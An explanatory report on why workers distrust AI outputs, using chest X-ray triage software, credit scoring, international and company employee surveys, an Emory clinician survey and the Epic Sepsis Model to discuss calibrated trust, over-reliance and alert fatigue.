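# Low Trust in AI Outputs at Work and Its Consequences for Medical Diagnosis and Lending

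## What it means to trust an AI output in a diagnosis or a loan decision

Hospitals and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to inform decisions that people still make. An AI system marks a shadow on a chest X-ray, or estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and a radiologist or loan officer then decides what to do. The system's prediction, score, recommendation or text is an AI output, for which business surveys often use the term "AI-generated insight". Many employees say in surveys that they do not trust such outputs, and trust tends to be lower where a decision seriously affects a patient or borrower. This distrust may be harmful prejudice or good sense, depending on which cases the system gets wrong and what people do when its output contradicts them.

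### The chest X-ray

A family doctor often requests the chest X-ray that leads to a lung cancer diagnosis. A radiographer takes the image and software analyses it. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement at five English sites. The software produced an extra copy of the image with the suspicious region marked and the finding labelled, and it could also move the X-ray up the queue for urgent reading. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) or a specially trained radiographer then read the X-ray with this output available and wrote the report.

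The human reader also knows the patient's age and medical history and can look at earlier X-rays. One consultant radiologist complained to the interviewers that the tool was "just saying there's a blob there". UK rules do not allow AI to be the sole reader, so the person who writes the report makes the final decision on the image. If the report raises a suspicion, the patient goes for a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail, and specialists settle the diagnosis.

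An AI reading of an X-ray can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm puts a healthy person through a CT scan and an anxious wait, and the health service pays for the scan. If the software misses a cancer, doctors find it later, when treatment costs more and may do less good. The *Committee discussion* from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on new technology, considers both kinds of error in weighing X-ray software.

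*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a large English trial of 93,326 X-rays, after which doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers. When both the AI and the written report classed the X-ray as abnormal, patients waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis. In 53 cases the AI had flagged something but the report classed the X-ray as normal, and those patients waited a median of 106 days. Some of these flags may have concerned something other than the tumour, so the whole delay shouldn't be blamed on readers ignoring a correct warning. Acting on every flag would also have meant following up many false alarms. On the X-rays where the AI and the report disagreed, expert reviewers upheld only 1,306 of the 7,089 nodules (small round spots) that the AI had marked. Both the AI and human readers miss some cancers because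 X-rays detect only four out of five, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

### The loan application

A loan applicant states their income, existing debts and what the money is for. The lender adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have repaid debts. A credit model then turns this information into a score or a probability of default (failure to repay). The lender or a supplier has fitted the model to past loans with known outcomes.

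Some lenders set cut-offs for a model's output in advance, then approve the safest applications, refuse the riskiest and send the rest to a loan officer. Others show an officer the model's recommendation on every application and let the officer override it by making a different final decision. Officers may override because of soft information, meaning facts about a borrower that are hard to put into a database, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. In some consumer lending, no employee looks at the individual application, so whoever chose the cut-off has already made the decision.

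Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $10,000 on one that defaults. Lending is profitable on average only if the probability of default is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. With that cut-off, the lender refuses applicants with a 12% risk, although 88 out of 100 of them would have repaid. For those 88, the refusal may mean no house or no business, and the lender's calculation does not include that loss. A default also hurts the borrower, who is left with the debt and a damaged credit record.

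The errors also differ in whether anyone discovers them. A CT scan usually reveals a false alarm, a missed cancer tends to become apparent eventually, and a lender can see when a borrower defaults. But when a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, it never learns that the person would have repaid.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an AI output, and reliance is the act of following that output in a decision. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, gives the standard account of the difference. It describes trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about a system and feeds into an intention to rely on it. That intention may not lead to action, since an operator can trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice they do not trust. *Appropriate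 Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Surveys measure trust by recording people's attitudes. Respondents usually have no particular output to judge, and there is no right answer to compare their replies with. Researchers can measure reliance in an experiment by giving participants a case and an AI output, then recording their decisions. The researchers know whether the output was right.

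People's stated trust in an AI system only loosely matches how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot and saw the right answer after each conversation. Students whose chatbot had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them were persuaded by it on the fifth question. That question was the one each student had felt least sure about, which probably explains much of the result,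 since people who have no idea of the answer may take advice even from a source they consider poor.

People can under-rely on an AI output, by rejecting or discounting it when it is right, or over-rely on it, by accepting it when it is wrong. A common source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of under-reliance, they mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. NICE worries about over-reliance in diagnosis, where a clinician who knows that software has labelled an X-ray normal may approach it with a preconceived idea and be less likely to notice an abnormality.

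Rejecting a correct AI output (under-reliance) and accepting a wrong one (over-reliance) can each lead to a missed problem or a false alarm. A radiologist may miss a cancer by dismissing a correct warning, or send a healthy person for a scan by dismissing a correct all-clear. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score may turn away a good borrower or fund a loan that goes bad, depending on whether the score overstated or understated the risk.

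### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See are the usual reference for the idea, though they credit the term to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Their graph plots the person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

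A single level of trust for a whole system is rarely good enough, because most systems do some things better than others. For example, on the X-rays where the software in the trial by Woznitza and colleagues disagreed with the report, it had marked 79% of the nodules that expert reviewers confirmed, but only 29% of the cases in which the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) was too wide. A radiologist with calibrated trust would take some reassurance from the absence of a nodule mark, but none from the absence of a mediastinum mark.

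This kind of case-by-case judgement is possible only if the system's errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to rely in every case on whichever is better on average, the AI or the person.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust requires someone who can judge whether the output was correct, and in many real decisions no one can. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. A loan officer gets no feedback on refused applicants, and a radiologist may wait months to learn about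 a missed cancer. On this evidence, experience alone will not calibrate their trust very well.

### Two measures and an invented example

Counting how often people agree with an AI system does not measure reliance, since someone who would have reached the same answer anyway has not relied on anything. Schemmer and colleagues get round this by having people decide first, then showing them the AI output, then letting them decide again. They set aside the cases in which the output merely confirms the first judgement, and calculate two shares from the rest:

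- Switching to a correct output = cases in which the person started wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person started wrong and the AI was right.
- Holding firm against a wrong output = cases in which the person started right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person started right and the AI was wrong.

The paper calls these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 100% on both.

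Take an invented radiologist who judges 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal, sees the AI output for each and then gives a final answer.

| First judgement | AI output | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Right in all 65 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong in all 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 8, ends wrong in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 7, ends wrong in 3 |

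The radiologist switches to a correct output in 8 of 20 cases (40%) and rejects a wrong one in 7 of 10 (70%). The same person therefore trusts the AI too little in 12 cases and too much in 3. A questionnaire with one overall trust score would not show this difference, and neither would the agreement rate, which looks healthy at 81%.

Alone, the radiologist would have been right 75 times and the AI 85 times. Together they are right 80 times. Following the AI every time would raise the total to 85, which is the best argument for just telling people to trust it more, but a radiologist who could tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones would reach 95. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the phrase "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so this radiologist's 80 does not qualify.

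Their own experiment had results similar to the example. A hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They switched to correct AI advice in 29.6% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 71.9% of the cases where their first answer was right. Switching so rarely was more reasonable than it may seem, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale. A second group, which also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, switched to correct advice in 38.9% of cases but reported almost the same trust, 4.40, so asking only about trust would have missed the difference.

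In other experiments, people tended to rely on AI too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw no explanations followed correct advice 69.9% of the time and overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time, although the first figure may include cases in which they agreed with the AI from the start. Whether people more often reject correct advice or accept wrong advice seems to depend heavily on the task and on who is doing it, but there is little laboratory evidence on how much the person matters. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, who lack a radiologist's training and responsibility to patients.

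## A survey of employees in 47 countries, and what company surveys add

Surveys reach far more workers than laboratory experiments do, but they record only what people report about themselves. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 were working. About half of the workers were willing to trust AI at work. Companies that sell software to large employers have also run surveys, and in one of these the figure for ordinary staff was 9%.

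### The sample and the trust question

Gillespie and Lockey work at the University of Melbourne. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, partly funded the survey, but the university team ran it and analysed the results independently. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the team collected just over 1,000 online responses in each country from commercial research panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. The samples mostly matched each country's population on age, gender and region, but they included too many university graduates in emerging economies and too many city dwellers in China, Egypt and Nigeria. The workers include self-employed people (16%) and business owners (7%), who have no employer pressing them to use AI.

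The team defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. They asked people how willing they were to rely on AI output in their work and decisions, and to share information with AI tools so the tools could do work tasks for them. The seven-point scale ran from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and anyone who scored at least "somewhat willing" counted as trusting.

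That standard is easy to meet, and including data sharing probably makes it easier. Among the general public, 57% were willing to share information with AI in health care, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. The team found the same kind of difference for other uses of AI, so the share of workers who would rely on an AI output may be a few points below the headline figure. However, some people who don't count as trusting aren't distrustful either. Across the uses of AI that the public rated, 46% were willing to trust it, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither.

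### How many workers trust AI

On this measure, 53% of workers trusted AI for work. The average was 45% in advanced economies and 63% in emerging ones. Countries ranged from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria. The gap between advanced and emerging economies remained after the team adjusted for age and education.

Trust also varied by industry. In information technology and in finance and insurance, 62–67% of workers trusted AI at work, compared with only 46–48% in health care and social assistance and in arts and entertainment. The survey can't show whether lenders trust AI more than hospitals do, because the team did not try to make the sample representative of each industry, and a health care worker may be a receptionist. Most respondents probably weren't thinking of diagnostic software or credit models either. Among employees who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT,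 and only 18% used a system built or customised for their organisation. Their trust in general-purpose tools may not extend to a score that denies someone a mortgage.

The general public trusted medical AI more than other kinds, with 52% willing to trust it, compared with 44% for generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) and 42% for AI used in hiring and promotion. Before answering, respondents read that doctors use medical AI to inform their decisions. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people's trust in doctors carries over to the software. If so, the 52% partly reflects trust in the human who checks the output.

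The team had run a similar survey in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, the share of workers in those countries who used AI had risen from 54% to 67%, while average trust in AI at work had slipped from 4.5 to 4.3 on the seven-point scale. Trust fell in 10 of the 17 countries. The drop was largest in Brazil, from 77% of workers to 56%, and Japan also saw a big one, from 43% to 27%. (Japan's 27% is lower than the 31% above, presumably because the comparison uses only questions that appeared in both years.)

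Gillespie and colleagues think workers ran into errors, including the invented facts known as hallucinations, and adjusted their expectations in a healthy way, which would be a move towards calibrated trust. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't measure how accurate anyone's tools were, and each round had different respondents. Those in 2022 may also have had another sort of AI in mind, since few had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The newer survey is almost two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so trust today could be higher or lower.

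### Careless use alongside low trust

If nearly half of workers don't trust AI, one might expect them to check its outputs closely. Many don't. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, a short summary of the same survey, 66% of employees have used AI output without evaluating it and 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both totals include people who answered "rarely". The full answers are less dramatic:

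| "At your work, how often have you…" | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in less effort because you could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

So 42% of employees who use AI skip the evaluation at least sometimes, and 31% make AI-related mistakes at least sometimes. These figures are still high, and the true ones may be higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that makes them look bad. But the survey can't show how many of the unchecked outputs were wrong, so it doesn't measure over-reliance the way experiments with clinicians do. It also didn't record how serious the mistakes were, so sending an email with the wrong date counts the same as misquoting a contract.

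Low trust and careless use can coexist partly because the employees who distrust AI may not be the ones who use it carelessly. The questions about careless use concern employees who use AI, while 27% of all employees never use it at work. A person who distrusts AI and avoids it lowers the trust figure without affecting the figures in the table.

A person can distrust AI and still use it carelessly. Checking a summary of a routine meeting, for example, may take more time than it is worth. Some people may rely on AI because they feel they have to. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it, and 43% had at least sometimes felt unable to finish their work without it. Employees under more strain at work reported more careless use, although the correlation was moderate (0.31).

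Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees who were similar in other respects, such as their knowledge of AI, those who trusted AI more checked its outputs less. An employee one standard deviation higher on trust scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on critical engagement, which measures habits such as verifying an output before using it. A campaign that only raised trust might therefore lead to more unchecked errors.

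### What goes with higher trust

On average, 83% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if the organisation using it took certain precautions ("assurance measures" in the survey). The most popular was a right to keep one's data out of the system (86%). Monitoring accuracy, training staff and allowing people to correct or override an output each got 84%. Independent third-party checks came last, at 74%, which is a little surprising because they are the hardest of these measures for a company to fake.

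These answers are weak evidence of how much safeguards would raise trust, because people were responding to a list of sensible precautions that required nothing of them, and few had reason to disagree. Demand for safeguards grew in the 17 countries that the team surveyed twice, with agreement rising from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, while trust fell.

Among the public, the best predictor of trust was a factor that combined belief that existing laws make AI safe with confidence in the institutions that develop and use it. Its standardised coefficient was 0.62, meaning that people one standard deviation higher on this factor were 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, with the other factors held equal. The coefficient was 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI, 0.11 for knowing about AI and −0.08 for worrying about its risks. The team warns against treating these attitudes as causes of trust.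 In a single questionnaire, someone who already likes AI will probably give favourable answers about the laws, the companies and the benefits.

Employees used AI more often (0.23) when their employer had an AI strategy, encouraged its use and helped staff to understand it, but this support had no discernible link to how carefully they checked outputs. Where the employer monitored its AI systems, protected data and made named people accountable, employees used AI slightly less often (−0.09) and checked its outputs slightly more (0.11). Both effects are small, but this pattern is closer to what a hospital or a bank should want. In organisations that used AI, 55% of employees in advanced economies thought the safeguards were adequate, compared with 71% in emerging economies.

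In the same analysis, trust had almost no separate connection with how often people used AI (0.05). Knowledge of AI was much more strongly linked to use (0.46), and also to more checking (0.41). Trust and use are correlated in the raw data (0.46), but most of that correlation seems to reflect other things that trusting employees have in common. This counts against the idea, common in business surveys, that employers must win their staff's trust before they will use AI.

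Gillespie and colleagues warn against treating low trust in advanced economies as a deficit. They call it a rational response to the current state of AI and its regulation, and to people's limited knowledge of AI. They may be right, but their data can't establish this, because whether caution is rational depends on how often the systems are wrong.

### Three company surveys

WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells a program that guides employees through a firm's other applications, and promotes it as what makes workplace AI effective. For its 2026 survey, an outside agency questioned 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office workers online in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), 9% of the workers trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions,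 compared with 61% of the senior leaders.

Managers also trusted AI at work more than other employees did in the Melbourne data (about 65%, against 41–53% in other occupations), so the direction of WalkMe's gap is believable. But the Melbourne gap is 12 to 24 points, and WalkMe's is 52. Executives are more senior than most managers, which may account for some of the difference. The question probably accounts for more, because executives make business-critical decisions and many office workers don't, so the two groups were probably picturing different things. In the introduction to *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), WalkMe complains that most employees use AI to rewrite an email or run a quick summary. A worker with only that experience has little basis for trusting AI with a major decision. The executives' higher level of trust (61%) isn't obviously more justified, since people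 who approve the purchase of a tool may see fewer of its errors than those who use it.

WalkMe also found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools at least once in the past 30 days and done the task by hand, and that another 33% had not used AI at all. In the *Fortune* article *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) added these figures together and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting AI. The headline made the stronger claim that 80% of workers were refusing outright to use it.

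The numbers don't support the idea of a rebellion against AI. If 33% had not used it, the 54% who bypassed it at least once make up about four-fifths of the 67% who had. That group would include someone who used AI a hundred times in a month and wrote one sensitive email without it. People use most tools selectively in this way. Lichtenberg also notes that WalkMe describes the non-users as people the technology has not reached, with little training or support, rather than as resisters.

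The second company, insightsoftware, sells reporting and data software to finance departments. Its article *Why Don’t Data Leaders Trust AI?* presents a 2026 survey of 114 people in charge of data and analytics, 51% of whom trusted AI-generated insights. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The company describes the result as half of organisations trusting AI, although it surveyed individuals. Its question measured confidence that the insights are accurate and reliable, which is not quite the same as willingness to depend on the system. The article ends by recommending the company's own product, Simba Intelligence, as a way to reduce hallucinations and trace each answer to its source.

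The same respondents reported that only 31% of their AI projects had got past the pilot stage. Distrust of the outputs was part of the reason, but more respondents cited security and governance problems (58%) than inaccurate or inconsistent outputs (39%) or an inability to verify results (31%). Separately, 63% reported delays in preparing their data. Stopping a pilot because its outputs are wrong is the right decision, so a low share of projects past the pilot stage does not by itself indicate too little trust.

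Culture Amp, which sells staff survey software, had by far the largest sample, at 112,000 people. According to ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now is admit*, eight in ten trusted their employer to use AI responsibly, though employees who trust their employer can still doubt the answers its chatbot gives. Only 58% said that leaders had clearly explained the purpose of new AI tools. Culture Amp advises managers to communicate more openly, which could also help it sell its software.

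BCG, a consultancy that helps companies reorganise around AI, also measured trust in people in *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 10,990 respondents. At companies that had redesigned their work around AI, 44% fully trusted what leaders told them about it, compared with 26% at companies that had only handed out tools. The redesign may not explain the difference, since better-run companies may both redesign work well and have more credible leaders.

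### Why the figures run from 9% to over half

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked to trust | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkMe, workers | 2,050 office workers at large employers | AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 9% |
| insightsoftware | 114 data and analytics leaders | The accuracy of AI-generated insights | 51% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 32,352 workers | AI for work in general, including sharing data with it | 53% |
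| WalkMe, executives | 1,700 senior leaders at large employers | AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% |
| Culture Amp, via ITPro | 112,000 people | Their employer to use AI responsibly | 80% |

The gap between 9% and 53% is most likely due to the decisions people had in mind. The Melbourne question covered any work purpose, so a respondent could say yes while thinking only of a minor task such as tidying an email. The WalkMe question excluded such tasks. Another result from Gillespie and colleagues supports this explanation. When they asked how much say AI should have in managerial decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay, 45% of respondents preferred a split of 75% human and 25% AI, and another 14% wanted no AI involvement. So 59% wanted people to have the larger say, even though a majority of workers in the same survey were willing to trust AI for work.

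This fits the idea that trust falls as the stakes rise, but the two surveys also differ in country, employer size and date. Country alone can matter a lot, since results for the Melbourne question ranged from 31% to 81% across countries. A proper test would ask the same people the same question and change only the stakes.

Who is included in the sample also matters. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) excluded everyone who never used generative AI at work. That is sensible for studying users, but it also leaves out people who avoid AI because they distrust it. Non-users in general are a sizeable group, and those who distrust AI may be too. PwC's *Employees who use GenAI the most see the biggest impact* (2025), which draws on nearly 50,000 employees in 48 economies, found that 54% had used AI in the previous 12 months and only 14% used generative AI every day at work.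 These figures are more recent than the Melbourne ones, but they measure use rather than trust, and many people who have no need for a tool have no opinion about trusting it.

### What low trust costs an employer

Surveys are useful for measuring how common an attitude is and whether managers and their staff share it. They can also reveal problems that an employer would otherwise miss. In the WalkMe survey, for example, 88% of executives were confident that employees had adequate tools, but only 21% of workers agreed.

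Company surveys are much worse at measuring the losses caused by distrust. WalkMe's estimate of 51 lost working days a year covers every kind of digital frustration. The figure matches the 7.9 hours a week that workers reportedly lost, multiplied by 52 weeks and divided into eight-hour days, with no allowance for holidays. WalkMe blames the rapid introduction of AI for the increase from 36 days in 2025, but the survey shows only that the two happened at the same time.

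Lichtenberg calls the 7.9 hours almost equal to the time AI saves, citing an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists of 40 to 60 minutes a day for workers who use it correctly. But that saving comes to only 3.3 to 5 hours over a five-day week. The 7.9 hours also cover time lost to slow or confusing software in general, so they don't measure time lost to distrust of AI.

Bypassing an AI tool hurts the employer only if using it would have gone better. Suppose an employee skips the tool ten times in a month and spends an extra 20 minutes on each task, for a total of 200 minutes. If two of the outputs would have contained errors that took three hours each to fix, bypassing the tool avoided 360 minutes of corrections, a net saving of 160 minutes. If only one output would have contained such an error, the employer lost 20 minutes. A survey that counts bypasses cannot distinguish these cases, because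 the respondents never saw the outputs they avoided.

Time spent checking AI's work is similarly hard to interpret. ITPro reports that at one company in the Culture Amp survey, employees saved 11 hours a week with AI and then spent 6.4 of them feeding it data, correcting its outputs and tidying up its work. Some of that time was surely wasted, but some of it went to catching mistakes that would have reached a customer, so not all 6.4 hours should be counted as time lost to distrust of AI.

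Distrust also seems to keep fewer people from using AI than headlines suggest. Among the 27% of employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey who never used AI at work, 58% said this was because the tools weren't helpful or necessary for their job. Only 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said it was because they didn't trust the tools. In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15–20% of non-users mentioned distrust. People who use AI but discount its output could be a larger problem, but these surveys have no question that would identify them. An employer would have to compare the AI output, the employee's decision and the eventual outcome in each case. Lenders have such records for the loans they grant, and hospitals have them for the patients they follow up.

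## Emergency and intensive-care staff, whose trust falls as patients get sicker

A study at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, came close to asking the same people the same question while changing only the stakes, which the employee surveys never did. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 clinicians whether they trusted AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. Seventy-five percent trusted them for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% did for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Whether that drop is a mistake depends on how well hospital AI works on very sick people. Researchers have tested one common tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, often enough to give a partial answer.

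### Four kinds of patient

The survey ran from February to April 2025. Of the respondents, 39 worked in an intensive care unit (ICU), 13 in an emergency department and 5 elsewhere. They included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The table counts everyone who trusted AI "somewhat" or "strongly".

| Patient | Clinicians who trusted AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) | 63–85% |
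| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) | 35–60% |
| Critically ill, in the ICU | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32–57% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32–57% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is small, but the drop after the first row is too large to attribute to chance. The other three rows don't differ reliably from one another, and the gap between 47% and 44% is only two people. So trust fell once, between stable patients and everyone else. However, the number of respondents reporting strong distrust kept rising, from one for stable patients to four for deteriorating patients and seven for ICU patients.

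Staff trusted AI no more for a newly arrived emergency patient without a diagnosis than for a critically ill one, even though the undiagnosed patient might have nothing serious. They may have been reacting to uncertainty about what was wrong as well as to the danger to the patient.

In follow-up interviews, five of the clinicians considered the case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock, a life-threatening collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. They were sceptical of AI for the routine first steps, such as giving fluids and choosing an antibiotic, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their answers make sense, since AI has little to add where doctors already have a protocol. The survey question did not distinguish between simple and difficult decisions, and a very sick patient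 may need either.

These findings come from volunteers in one health system. The team recruited through email lists, flyers and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Staff with strong views on AI were probably more likely to respond, and the confidence intervals don't account for this possible bias. The survey used hypothetical patients, so it measured trust in AI rather than how much staff rely on it in practice. The answers are also more than a year and a half old.

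### Reasons for distrust, and the alerts staff preferred

Only 2 of the 57 respondents considered AI potentially disruptive, and 63% agreed that it makes care more efficient. But only 47% agreed that it provides reliable insights, and 79% thought that relying on it too much puts patients at risk. The same share said that understanding an AI output makes them trust it more.

In interviews with 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, several blamed the data. An emergency doctor complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", the pulse, blood pressure and other readings that many hospital models depend on. An ICU doctor worried about patients from groups with little data, and about colleagues who treat AI output as "golden". Interviewees also wanted to be able to override a recommendation. Of the 22 survey respondents who had used AI in clinical work, 12 named insufficient training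 as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on hospital staff, lists similar reasons for distrusting sepsis warnings, including frequent false alarms and algorithms whose workings staff can't see.

Darla and colleagues conclude that staff believe graver decisions need more human judgement. That is plausible, but they support it with a remark from a nurse who trusts AI "50%" and still reasons through each case. In that remark, the nurse does not mention how sick the patient is. The interviews give a better explanation of why staff distrust AI than of why that distrust grows with severity.

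The interviewers also showed people three pairs of mock alerts, all about switching an infected patient from saline to a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert with buttons to accept or reject the change over one that had already changed the order and left the clinician to cancel the change. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the research, and two more wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred the version that did not mention AI. These preferences are only tentative evidence for designers, because the two alerts in each pair differed in several ways and several members of the team are running a trial of the real alert.

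Some of the staff's preferences could do harm. A clinician in a hurry can easily miss or postpone an optional alert, and Darla and colleagues acknowledge that the designs staff like may not work best. Leaving out the word "AI" also makes it harder for a doctor to tell the patient that AI was used. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tells them when AI is used in their care.

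### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It can kill quickly, and doctors often struggle to recognise it while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of patient-record software to US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of it. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

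In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

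At the threshold that Michigan Medicine used, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value), as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. In numbers of hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
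| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Before anyone looked at the model's output, a patient had a 6.6% chance of sepsis. An alert raised this to 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%, so a nurse could take almost no reassurance from not seeing one.

Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so Epic did not lack data. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the model's weak performance on Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Though Singh did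 not say Epic had miscalculated, he considered its definition less useful to patients and hospitals.

A model developed the way Epic's was may partly learn to detect that doctors are already worried. A later University of Michigan study tested this by using only data from before patients were tested or treated for sepsis. The model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

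Staff therefore got many alerts about patients they were already treating. In the 2021 study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 183 involved sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

### How false alarms teach staff to ignore an alert

Suppose a nurse checks every sepsis alert and 12% of them are correct. The nurse would be right to expect any given alert to be false. There is a 53% chance (0.88⁵) that the first five alerts are all false and a 28% chance that the first ten are. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one case takes more than 80 minutes on average, which the nurse could have spent with other patients.

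An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth answering. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A 12% chance of sepsis could easily justify ten minutes at the bedside if nobody has examined the patient recently. However, people who hear many false alarms tend to stop distinguishing between alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

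*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. The review also cites a study in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per patient rose, which would affect important alerts too.

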